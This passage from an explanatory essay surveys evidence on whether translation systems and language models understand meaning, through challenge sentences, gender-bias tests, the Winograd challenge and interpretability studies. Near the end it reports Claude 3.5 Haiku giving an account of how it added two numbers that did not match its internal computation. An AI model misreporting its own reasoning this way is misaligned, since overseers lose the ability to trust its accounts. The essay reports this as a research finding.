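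*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because the scale of their work kept growing. If computing power had stopped growing, they might have looked for different methods. Sennrich and Zhang's results make this plausible, at least for data. Neural translation seemed to need many millions of words while researchers tuned it for large collections, but when Sennrich and Zhang tuned it for a small one, 100,000 words were enough to match the older method.

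## Tests designed to expose a lack of understanding

A program can translate most sentences correctly by following the most common pattern, so a good average score is little evidence of what it understands. Testers therefore write sentences for which the common pattern gives the wrong translation. "John likes Mary" keeps its word order in French, but "John misses Mary" becomes "Mary manque à John", literally "Mary is lacking to John". A program that treats "misses" like "likes" produces a French sentence that means Mary misses John.

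Bar-Hillel and Wilks used sentences of this kind, about a pen and about soldiers, to argue about machines without testing any on them. Researchers have since written hundreds of such sentences and tested working systems on them. Understanding here means working out what situation a text describes, using facts the text leaves out if necessary.

### Hofstadter tries Google Translate

In *The Shallowness of Google Translate*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (2018) tried Google Translate on French, German and Chinese. Hofstadter, who had once spent a year translating Pushkin's novel in verse *Eugene Onegin*, was baffled to learn that a friend and a Danish acquaintance used the service to write to each other, though each was fluent in the other's language. Journalists were also suggesting that Google's new neural networks might soon reduce human translators to checking machine output,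 an idea that he said frightened and revolted him.

Hofstadter's first text described a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car, his towels and her towels", and a library each. Google Translate gave "sa voiture et sa voiture" and "ses serviettes et ses serviettes". In English, "his" and "her" agree with the owner. In French, the possessive agrees with the thing owned, so a car is "sa voiture" whether it belongs to a man or a woman. Each of these words is a correct translation, but a French reader can't tell that one car is his and the other hers. A translator has to notice that the contrast between the owners is the point and add words that aren't in the English, as Hofstadter did with "sa voiture à elle et sa voiture à lui" (her car and his car). The program also treated the "s" in "hers" as a plural and gave the woman several libraries.

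He then had the program translate his own French back into English. It produced "his own car and his own car", and made the same mistake with the towels and the libraries. This failure is more damaging because the French includes the words "à elle", so translating it correctly requires no knowledge of how couples live. A Language Log post, *"Human parity" in machine translation*, describes a similar case. The heroine of a French passage was called Camille, a name for either sex, and Google Translate used masculine pronouns for her throughout. It still did so when the writer changed her name to Marie.

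The German passage came from a book about the Vienna Circle by the mathematician Karl Sigmund. It describes nationalist professors after the First World War who wanted to keep the "Ungeraden", their word for undesirable people, out of the universities. Google Translate translated this as "the odd", since "ungerade" normally describes odd numbers. The passage adds that the professors considered women scholars out of the question anyway, and that they agreed on little so firmly. Google Translate dropped the ending that marks the scholars as women and produced "scientists did not question anyway" and "There were few of them".

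The program did worse with Chinese. Hofstadter chose a few lines from a memoir by the playwright Yang Jiang about her husband, Zhongshu, who had joined a committee translating the works of Mao. Zhongshu's name contains the character for "book", and the translation at one point called him "the book of fear in the book". It also made him a graduate student, when in fact he supervised graduate students. A visitor had assumed that the new job would make him a kind of imperial aide, and the program translated the old title for that position as "South study walking". Hofstadter didn't know the title either. He looked it up with Google's search engine and spent hours working through the Chinese web pages he found.

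Hofstadter concluded that the program was useful but that its statistics "merely relate words to other words, not to ideas". A friend had asked whether a million or a billion times more data would fix this, and he thought it would not. He had no objection in principle to a machine that understands, but he thought machines would translate admirably only when they were "as filled with ideas, emotions, and experiences as human beings are". He believed that was extremely far away, though he has since changed his mind about how far.

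### Linguists and programmers reply

Victor Mair, a specialist in Chinese, ran the Chinese passage through Google Translate himself for a Language Log post, *Don't blame Google Translate* (Mair, 2018). The result was somewhat better. It got Zhongshu's name right in two places out of three, but still described him as a graduate student. Mair thought that nobody in their right mind would expect a machine to match a skilled human translator, and that the service was good for getting the gist. A reader in Taiwan replied that he had just used it on a restaurant review and couldn't tell whether the reviewer liked the place.

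Another reader argued that "the odd" was closer to the German than "undesirables", because a mathematician had put the word in quotation marks and was probably making a pun. A different reader, David Marjanović, agreed with Hofstadter about the women scholars and the French, but noticed that the German text had "frage" with a lowercase "f" instead of the standard capital. That makes the noun "question" look like a form of the verb "to ask", which may have contributed to one of the worst errors in the output, "did not question".

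The most important criticism came from a doctoral student in language processing, who pointed out that Hofstadter had explained with great confidence why the program went wrong but had seen only its output, so his explanations were guesses. The network processes whole sentences, and in theory the context could have led it to the right sense of "Ungeraden". The same mistake could come from a program that has nothing like ideas or from one that has them and uses them badly.

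In *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (Shallit, 2018), the computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit objected to the standard. He compared the complaint that Google Translate isn't really reading to a complaint that aeroplanes don't flap their wings. He wrote that what matters is whether the translation is any good, and pointed out that he could translate a passage about war without having been in one. A commenter replied that Hofstadter was asking how intelligent the translator is, and that by intelligence he meant making analogies, noticing patterns and having fluid concepts. Shallit asked how anyone would test for fluid concepts.

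Shallit was right that Hofstadter's essay never shows that his way of translating is the only good one. Systems with no experience of marriage or war now match hired translators on news in widely used languages, so machines didn't need emotions and experiences to translate that kind of text. Literature, which Hofstadter cared about most, remains harder. His prediction about data is difficult to judge, because the systems that overtook the Google Translate of 2018 had better methods as well as more text.

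### Sentences written to be hard

Hofstadter chose a handful of passages from books he was reading, too few to calculate a success rate. Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017) took a more systematic approach in *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*. They wrote 108 short English sentences, each with one feature that French handles differently. Three native French speakers answered one yes-or-no question about each translation, such as whether the verb agrees with its subject, and ignored any other mistakes. Almost all the words in the sentences occurred at least 100 times in the training text, so that a failure would not just be due to an unknown word.

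| | Challenge sentences right | BLEU on a standard test |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based system | 31% | 34.2 |
| Phrase-based system with extra French text | 32% | 36.5 |
| Neural system | 53% | 36.9 |
| Google's neural system, December 2016 | 68% | not measured |

The extra French text raised the phrase-based system's BLEU score by 2.3 points but improved its result on the hard sentences by only one percentage point. Switching to a neural method improved the result on those sentences by 21 points and hardly changed BLEU. The first neural system and the plain phrase-based one were trained on the same translated text, so the network must have learned something from it that the phrase table did not capture.

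Much of that involved grammatical links between words that are far apart. In "The repeated calls from his mother should have alerted us", the French verb has to agree with "calls", not with "mother", the noun next to it. Both neural systems got all the sentences of this type right, and the phrase-based system got none right. Google's system also handled all six sentences like "The girl whom he was dancing with is rich", where French has to move "with" in front of "whom". Linguists in Chomsky's tradition have long treated this kind of movement as a central example of what strings of neighbouring words cannot capture.

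But no system could translate "John misses Mary" into French, or turn "swam across the river" into the French for "crossed the river by swimming". Contrary to the overall trend, the phrase-based system did best on common idioms. It got half of them right, while Google's neural system got a third and the other neural system none. Isabelle and colleagues suggested that neural systems were weak at raw memorisation, although critics accuse them of doing nothing else.

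Most categories had only three to six sentences, and nearly all of them tested grammar. A program can get verb agreement right without knowing anything about mothers or telephone calls, so the 68 percent is weak evidence of world knowledge. In *A Challenge Set for French → English Machine Translation*, Isabelle and Kuhn (2018) extended the method to 506 sentences in the opposite direction. Many of these test small words such as "en" and "par", whose English translation depends on context. Isabelle and Kuhn gave the set to Google Translate and DeepL in October 2017 and again in January 2018 to track changes in the systems. In October, DeepL did considerably better.

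Judging by hand is slow, so Rico Sennrich proposed an automatic method in 2016. The tester takes a correct translation, makes a copy with one deliberate error, and checks which version the network assigns a higher probability. The method suits pronouns because the tester only has to swap one for another. English "it", for example, becomes "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the gender of the noun it stands for. But Isabelle and colleagues pointed out that a network can assign the correct version a higher probability and still produce something else when it translates freely.

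Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, has kept a small collection of trick sentences since 2016. In *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences*, Davis (2023) reports running them through translation systems in March 2023. One resembles Hofstadter's problem with "sa". In French, Henry sits down between Marie and the stage, "de sorte que sa vue de la scène était bloquée". The view must be Marie's, since Henry is blocking it, but Google Translate, Bing, DeepL, ChatGPT and Bing Chat (which probably ran on GPT-4) all translated "sa vue" as "his view". Google Translate, ChatGPT and Bing Chat also reversed "Pierre's parents miss him", so that Pierre missed his parents, while DeepL, Bing and Systran now got it right.

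Davis warns against treating his collection as a benchmark, because he picks sentences that the leading programs get wrong. The state of the art improved steadily while he kept the collection, and all the systems he tested are several generations old.

### The doctor and the nurse

In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", "her" shows that the doctor is a woman. A Spanish translation has to show this too, with "la doctora", but most doctors in a program's training text are probably men. In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019) combined 3,888 such sentences from two earlier tests into a set called WinoMT. Half of those with "he" or "she" fit the stereotype for the job and half go against it. People agree about 95 percent of the time on whom the pronoun refers to. A program translated the sentences into eight languages,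 and software checked the grammatical gender of the person's job.

Google Translate gave the right gender in 64 percent of the French sentences, 53 percent of the Spanish and 38 percent of the Russian. The best result from any of the six systems was Microsoft's 74 percent in German. A program that translated everyone as male would have scored 47 percent. Some systems scored lower, probably partly because a translation counts as wrong if the test's software can't find a gender in it.

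All six systems did better when a person's job fitted the gender stereotype. The gap was 27 points for Google's French translations. Systran's gaps were often smaller, only 5 points in Arabic, but not because it made better use of the pronoun. Its Arabic scores were 49 points higher for men than for women. It made nearly everyone male, so its results for female doctors and female nurses were similar.

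Stanovsky and colleagues also tried putting "pretty" in front of the women and "handsome" in front of the men. The pronouns already indicated each person's sex, but adding the adjectives still raised Google's accuracy by about 10 points in Spanish and 11 in Russian. In one sentence, a janitor dislikes a baker "because she always messes up the kitchen". Google translated "baker" as the masculine "el panadero", even though it translated "she" as "ella". When "pretty" was added before "baker", Google used the feminine "la panadera". The program evidently relied more on the adjective next to the noun than on working out who "she" was.

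Newer systems have not fixed this problem. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) found that the models it tested that were built like today's chatbots were generally no more accurate on WinoMT than older, smaller translation systems. They too were more accurate when the person was a man or fit a gender stereotype. *HALF* (2025) compared chatbots using the same method. OpenAI's o4-mini showed the least bias in most languages, while models that anyone can download often had bias scores two to three times as high as the best score. Better systems have come out since both studies, but this is one of the few tests on which larger models have not reliably done better.

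Some tests measure only bias, which is a different fault from misunderstanding. Basque does not mark gender, so a Basque sentence about a nurse may give a translator into Spanish no sign of whether the nurse is a man or a woman. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) found that GPT-5's choices moderately followed the real shares of men and women in each job, with a correlation of 0.49. Following those shares may be undesirable, but it is a reasonable way to guess when the text doesn't indicate gender. In WinoMT, the sentence gives the doctor's gender, so a translation that makes the doctor a man is wrong.

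### The Winograd Schema Challenge

WinoMT borrowed its design from a test that its inventors hoped would replace the Turing test. In 1972 the computer scientist Terry Winograd published this example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but it means the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated". In 2010 Hector Levesque proposed using such pairs of sentences as a test and named them after Winograd.

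Levesque's best-known pair is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and the same sentence with "small" in place of "large". Changing that word changes what "it" refers to, from the trophy to the suitcase. Any rule that ignores the word, such as choosing the nearest noun, gets one sentence right and the other wrong, for a score of 50 percent. Levesque also ruled out pairs that a program could solve by counting how often words occur together, such as "racing car" and "fast" in a sentence about a racing car passing a school bus "because it was going so fast".

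The example is also a translation test. In French a trophy is masculine and a suitcase feminine, so the translator has to write "il" for one and "elle" for the other. Researchers who translated the collection into Portuguese had to drop eight sentences because they could not find a suitable version.

Levesque and his colleagues thought that a program could pass only if it had commonsense knowledge and could reason with it, and that such a program could act intelligently more generally. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best of six programs got 58 percent at the only competition, in 2016. The organisers had taken its 60 pronoun questions from existing texts, such as children's books, and meant them to be about as hard as Levesque's pairs. In May 2019 a program by Vid Kocijan got 72.5 percent on the standard collection of 273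 sentences. By November another group's program had reached 90.1 percent, compared with about 95 percent for people.

The programs that succeeded were language models trained on a very large amount of text, usually with extra training on pronoun questions. The extra training behind the 90 percent result used a new collection of about 44,000 questions from paid online workers. Hofstadter had warned Davis in a February 2011 email that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Another colleague, Ed Hovy, had predicted that a smart graduate student would solve it.

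Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the people behind the challenge, agree with Hofstadter. They write that it was a mistake to assume that working out what a pronoun refers to requires common sense just because people seem to use common sense to do it. They admitted the mistake and gave specific reasons, so nobody can accuse them of quietly changing the standard.

Some of their reasons are stronger than others. Later researchers found that word associations could solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree falls through a roof and someone has to get "it" repaired, which is easy to resolve because people repair roofs more often than trees. But removing all 37 still leaves 236. Yanai Elazar's group blamed lenient scoring, leftover clues in the sentences and answers that had leaked into the training text, and found that scores dropped significantly when they corrected for these. As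 Kocijan and colleagues note, Elazar's group studied models with extra training for the task, so the result may not apply to models without it.

Leaked answers can't explain every high score either. In June 2019 a language model scored 89 percent on a version of the challenge with test sentences from an unreleased collection, so it could not have memorised them. It may still have learned only how to handle sentences of that kind, which would be of little use in a practical task such as packing a suitcase.

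### New, altered and repeated questions

A system may answer a question correctly because it worked out the situation, or because its training text contained that question or many like it. Testers can distinguish these explanations, at least partly, by using new questions, altering old ones or asking the same thing again.

Testing a system on new questions prevents it from repeating memorised answers, but it can still apply a memorised pattern. *Translate With Care* (2025) shows how quickly a system can learn such a pattern. It examined sentences in which choosing either "he" or "she" would be biased. GPT-4 used a neutral pronoun in only 2.5 percent of these, while an older and much smaller translation model did so in 93 percent after training on the researchers' own examples. The small model did better because it had practised on the kind of sentence being tested, not because it understood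 people better than GPT-4.

Altering a test question shows whether a system used the information that determines the answer. Davis gave Google Translate the sentence "The mechanic we called to fix the clocks has stopped working". French has one verb for a person who stops working and another for a machine that breaks down, and Google Translate chose correctly. When he changed the sentence to several mechanics, it chose the verb for machines. One mechanic or several, they are still people, so the first answer can't have rested firmly on that fact. The paired questions in the Winograd challenge allow a similar check if a program gets credit only for answering both correctly. A program that ignores the changed word then scores zero instead of 50 percent.

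Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) used all three controls in *Humanity's First Exam*. In May and June 2026 they began writing new questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The finished exam has 544 questions in families of four. The questions in each family differ in wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The team has published only about a fifth of the exam, which keeps most of the answers out of future training text.

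The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on every try, the same five averaged 86 percent, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92 percent. One of the weaker models solved nearly every family when allowed several tries but scored 19 percent under the stricter rule, and a single-try score would not have shown most of that unreliability.

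A lower score under the stricter rule is not in itself a sign of memorisation, because some drop is unavoidable. If a model gets 97 percent of answers right and its mistakes fall at random, it will get four in a row right 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴). The top five also solved every family when they were allowed four tries, so their failures look more like lapses than a missing ability. The exam also exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once.

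Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers on the exam, which isn't a translation test. More reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text. Written trick questions no longer separate people from the best models very well. On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 such questions, the human score is 83.7 percent, based on only nine people, and Anthropic's Claude Fable scores 81.9 percent. SimpleBench's makers have since crossed out their statement that people outperform every model.

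People aren't perfectly consistent either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports an experiment with everyday questions, such as where Chicago is relative to someone who faces it and then turns right. Participants were later re-asked the questions they had got wrong, and their two answers agreed only moderately well. Few people would conclude from this that the participants don't know what turning right means. Inconsistent answers are evidence that a machine lacks understanding only if people answer the same questions, judged by the same rule, and the machine does clearly worse.

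## Evidence from inside translation and language models

If a phrase-based system translates "es gibt" as "there is", anyone can find out why by looking in its phrase table, which lists the pair with a probability calculated from counts. A person could read the whole table one entry at a time. None of the entries represents an idea, and nothing in the table connects "va" with "vont", though both are forms of the French verb "aller" ("to go").

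A neural network consists of millions or billions of unlabelled numbers, and a large share of them may contribute to every word it produces. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment whether a network has something like meanings. They use "meanings" for internal activity that depends on what a text is about rather than on its wording, and that affects what the network writes. This sense of the word does not require conscious comprehension.

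### Probes, interventions and circuits

When a network processes a sentence, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called activations, for every word piece. In probing, researchers record the activations and train a much smaller program, called a probe, to predict some property from them, such as whether the subject of the sentence is plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about the property. But the network may not use that information, and a powerful probe may learn to compute the property itself. A common check is to train the same kind of probe on the activations of an untrained network.

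An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers change the activations partway through the network, run the remaining layers as usual, and check whether the output changes as they predicted. If they switch the activity that seems to mean "plural" to "singular" and the verb changes from "are" to "is", the network was relying on that activity to choose the verb.

Circuit tracing tries to follow a whole computation from input to answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Single units in a network were generally thought to mix unrelated concepts, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the model, made up of 30 million "features". Each feature is active on only a few texts and often matches a concept that people recognise.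 The researchers then traced how the features influenced one another as the model produced an answer.

The resulting diagram describes the substitute model, so the researchers checked it by intervening in the real one. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published cases in which it worked.

### Portuguese into Spanish without examples

Some evidence of shared meaning across languages came from a translation system, before anyone had traced circuits inside language models. In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) trained one network on several language pairs at once. They kept the network's design and only added a marker to the start of each source sentence, naming the language to translate into. They trained one network on Portuguese sentences with English translations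 and English sentences with Spanish translations. They then gave it Portuguese sentences with the marker for Spanish, a combination that was not in its training data. This is called zero-shot translation, because the network has no training examples for that language pair.

| System translating Portuguese into Spanish | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Phrase-based, by way of English | 28.99 |
| Neural, by way of English | 30.91 |
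| Neural, trained on Portuguese-Spanish pairs | 31.50 |
| Zero-shot, trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish | 21.62 |
| Zero-shot, trained on both directions of each pair | 24.75 |
| The same network after some training on Portuguese-Spanish pairs | 31.77 |

The zero-shot translations were clearly worse than those that went through English, but they were real translations. The many similar words in Portuguese and Spanish must have helped. For Spanish and Japanese, which lack that similarity, a larger network scored 9.14 without training examples for that pair, about half the 18.00 it scored when translating through English.

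Adding the opposite directions raised the Portuguese-Spanish score by three points. That gain would be odd if the network learned each direction separately, because the extra examples taught it to read Spanish and write Portuguese, the reverse of what the test required. Johnson and colleagues thought it had learned a form of interlingua, a common representation between languages. In the last row of the table, the network caught up with the directly trained system using about a tenth as many Portuguese-Spanish examples, which also supports their view.

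They also had a network translate 74 sentences between English, Japanese and Korean, in all six directions. They then plotted the resulting 9,978 activation vectors in three dimensions. The vectors mostly grouped by meaning. For example, all six translations of a sentence about the height of the stratosphere lay together.

In the same kind of plot for Portuguese, English and Spanish, however, many of the zero-shot translations formed a large group separate from the other translations of the same sentences. The farther a zero-shot translation lay from its counterpart in a trained language pair, the lower its BLEU score tended to be (correlation −0.42). So the common representation was incomplete, and the network translated worse where it was missing.

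*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) measures the overlap in a version of NLLB-200, a translation network for about 200 languages. It compares the distance between words for different concepts with the distance between words for the same concept in different languages. If the network ignored meaning, the ratio would be about 1. For single words it was 1.15, which is barely better. But a word's vector turned out to be roughly a sum:

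vector ≈ concept + language

Subtracting the part that all words of a language have in common raised the ratio to 2.46. Between languages with different writing systems it rose to 2.60, so similar spelling can't explain the result. Each language still has its own place in the model, like the separate towers in Weaver's image, but the words within each are arranged in much the same way.

### "Flower" on the way from French to Chinese

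Most of the text used to train large language models is English, so a model might translate by turning the input into English first and then into the target language. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7 percent English and 0.13 percent Chinese.

A language model normally converts only the vector from its last layer into a prediction of the next word piece. Wendler and colleagues applied the same conversion to the vectors from earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. They gave the model four French words with their Chinese translations, and then "fleur", French for flower. In the largest version, which has 80 layers, the first 40 produced no sensible word. The English word "flower" appeared from about layer 41, and the Chinese word, 花, appeared only in the last ten layers. English also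 came first when the model filled a gap in a Chinese sentence, a task that involved no translation.

The lens can show only words, so the model may appear to translate through English even if it doesn't. If the model represented the concept of a flower independently of any language, the lens would still display the closest word. Wendler and colleagues also found that most of a middle-layer vector pointed in directions with little bearing on any output word. They concluded that the model passes through a space of concepts, which lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because English dominates the training text. This explanation fits their measurements better than a literal translation into English in the middle layers. However, they tested only single words and acknowledged that they understood little about how the space is organised.

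### The opposite of "small"

Lindsey and colleagues could examine this space in more detail because their features are not limited to words. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness, while other features represented the language and helped select the right word in it. Of the 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. But the three computations weren't identical, and only 10 of the 27 mattered enough to appear in the simplified diagram for every language.

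The interventions are more convincing than the counts. The researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in each language. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", also from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language. When they replaced the features for the language, the model gave the same answer in the new language. They had to turn the synonym features up to six times their natural strength, so this is not how the model behaves in ordinary use. But it is hard to see how features from an English prompt could produce a correct Chinese synonym unless both languages use the same mechanism.

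This kind of intervention isn't possible in a phrase-based system, because changing its entry for the French word "petit" would leave the Chinese entries the same.

To find out how often languages share features, Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active on paragraphs about many subjects with those active on the paragraphs' French and Chinese translations. The overlap was small in the first and last layers and larger in the middle. It was also larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese. English was still the default, since the shared features had stronger direct connections to English words.

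The method also showed that the model used a fact the text left out. Given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and features for Texas were active in an intermediate step. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin was also active, so the model was combining two facts and using a shortcut at the same time. Bar-Hillel thought translation needed this kind of inference from unstated facts, although inferring the capital of Texas is much easier than working out which kind of pen can hold a toy box.

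Another case concerned whether a model that produces one word at a time plans its rhymes in advance. In about half the poems studied, features for possible rhyming words such as "rabbit" were active before Claude began the second line of a couplet. When the researchers inserted features for a different final word in a sample of 25 poems, the model wrote a line ending in that word 70 percent of the time.

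If languages share most of the machinery, a model should translate well between any two languages that it handles well separately. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, tested this on two models with eight billion parameters each, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23. They tried to predict BLEU scores among 18 languages with a simple formula:

BLEU = a × skill in the source language + b × skill in the target language + c

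When a multiple-choice knowledge test was the measure of skill, the formula accounted for 74 percent of the variation in Llama's scores and 51 percent in Aya's. Adding the product of the two skills to the formula made almost no difference. That product is a poor measure of what is special about a pair like Spanish and Portuguese, but Brinton and colleagues also gave each language one score as a source and another as a target. These scores accounted for 93 and 88 percent of the variation, which leaves little to be explained by the particular pairing of languages.

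The pattern doesn't prove that the languages share a representation, because if Turkish is hard to write well, a system with separate mechanisms for every pair would also score badly into Turkish from every other language. Two other results strengthen the case for a shared representation. The parts of the network that contributed most to correct translations also affected its grammar when it worked in one language. Further training on text in a single language also produced much of the improvement that training on translations did. Brinton and colleagues caution that the models may still have needed translated text in their original training to develop shared representations.

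Wilks had accepted that a system might derive the structures it needed from statistics. Claude's features for smallness and for opposites developed during training, without anyone writing them.

### A board from a list of moves

A model's representations of smallness and Texas are hard to compare with the truth, because nobody has a complete description of either. A board game is easier to check because the position of every piece is known. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the whole position.

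Li and colleagues trained the network only on the names of squares, in the order of play, from 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it no rules, no board and no information about which squares were neighbours. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To rule out memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. That removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate rose only to 0.02 percent.

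They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Simple probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong for at least 20 percent of squares. More flexible ones were wrong for as few as 1.7 percent, compared with about 26 percent on an untrained network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that simple probes also work on the same network if they are trained to label discs as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of black or white. The earlier simple probes had failed because the researchers guessed wrongly how the network represented the colours.

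For the intervention, Li and colleagues changed the activations so that the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with the 2.68 expected if the change had no effect. When they repeated this with 1,000 positions that can't arise in any legal game, the average was 0.06.

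No list of moves in the training data could have led to those positions, so the network can't have been copying a continuation it had seen. This refutes the general claim that training on sequences can produce only a collection of surface statistics. It is weaker evidence about language, because a list of Othello moves completely determines the board, while a newspaper report leaves out most of the situation, and because even 20 million games describe only one very small world.

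Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, questioned how much of the board such networks learn. They reasoned that a network whose knowledge is organised around the board should use the board in new tasks. To test this, they gave every position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained networks on 100 examples, and checked whether different move sequences leading to the same position got the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70, and one that had never seen Othello scored 0.71.

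Vafa and colleagues also trained another type of network, called Mamba, to draw the board. It often put discs in the wrong places, yet the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. They concluded that the network had recovered "enough of" the board to find the legal moves. This is compatible with the earlier finding that Othello-GPT's predictions depended on the state of individual squares, because a network can use a board for one purpose without being able to use it for others.

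### Sums and orbits

Arithmetic is another subject where researchers know exactly what a proper method looks like. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models solve problems such as 226 − 68. To find which parts of a model the answer depended on, they replaced each part's activity, one at a time, with that part's activity during a different problem. In one version of Llama 3, the parts they identified accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance on problems it got right.

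Within those parts, Nikankin and colleagues found many separate units that each followed a simple rule, rather than the method children learn at school or a stored table of answers. One unit was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and slightly raised the scores of all the numbers in that range. Another rule might favour numbers ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy both, and with enough such rules 158 gets the highest score. They call this a "bag of heuristics", and could match 91 percent of the most important units to a rule of this kind.

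Unlike the methods taught in school arithmetic, a collection of partial rules is not guaranteed to work for numbers of any length. Similar rules may cause some translation errors, such as when Google Translate used the verb for machines in a sentence about several mechanics who had stopped working.

Partial rules can still be quite general. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude added 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one that estimated the size of the total and one that worked out its last digit. The second route used a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The same feature was active when the model was about to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal first appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers substituted a feature for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.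 The citation doesn't look like a sum, so matching surface patterns of words wouldn't lead a program to add.

The most striking negative result concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems, written as sequences of positions. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

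F ∝ m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. The network did badly. The researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and applied it to the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems. It found a different law each time, all of them nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), in which distance doesn't appear at all. A comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

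This resembles Chomsky's complaint about predicting swarms of bees from film. The network could predict where a planet would be next week, but what it had learned did not help it determine the force that moves the planet.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate word, so the network had to learn from scratch which intervals were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly find a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues instead entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

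The result then depended on how many past positions the network could use. With 100, a probe could recover the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. With only two, it could recover the force almost perfectly. The second result is less surprising than it sounds, because over short steps

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

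and a network that sees only two positions has to work out the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. Liu and colleagues had also simplified the problem by giving every system the same sun. They had in effect told the network where to look, much as IBM supplied its program with verb tables.

The network given 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately than the one given two. Training for prediction therefore favoured Kepler's ellipses over Newton's force, and Liu and colleagues conclude that good prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a model of how the world works. An ellipse is still a real regularity, and it is far more compact than a list of past positions. That level of knowledge would be enough for many translations. For example, a translator has to know that a toy box fits in a playpen, but doesn't need a theory of why solid objects can't pass through each other.

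### How Claude explained its sum

When Claude 3.5 Haiku had added 36 and 59 to get 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got the result. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, but the features active during the sum showed the two parallel routes. The model had learned to do sums separately from learning to explain them, and its explanation imitated the ones people write. A model's statement that it does or does not understand a sentence is therefore poor evidence either way.

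One network finds the legal moves on a board position that could never occur in play, and another gives a Chinese synonym after researchers insert features from an English prompt. Neither the "stochastic parrots" description nor Block's lookup machine fits these networks, though they may still fit a model that recites a famous passage. Nobody has traced more than a tiny fraction of what a large model does, so the experiments establish only that some of the processing goes beyond matching surface sequences.

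Bender and Koller could accept all these findings and keep their conclusion, because sharing a representation between French and Chinese does not connect it to anything outside language. The findings also leave Searle's argument intact. Some pages of the rulebook might deal with smallness in any language, but the man in the room would have no way to tell which. If researchers wrote "small" on those pages in English, he would begin to learn some Chinese, but only from the labels.

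## Forecasts for general AI and how they turned out

In 1954, researchers from IBM and Georgetown University had a machine translate 49 carefully selected Russian sentences. They predicted that they would solve translation "within the next few years", according to a translator's 2018 essay in the online magazine Popula. Their forecast was only about translation, but later forecasters used translation to predict when general AI would arrive, and their predictions depended on what they thought translation requires.

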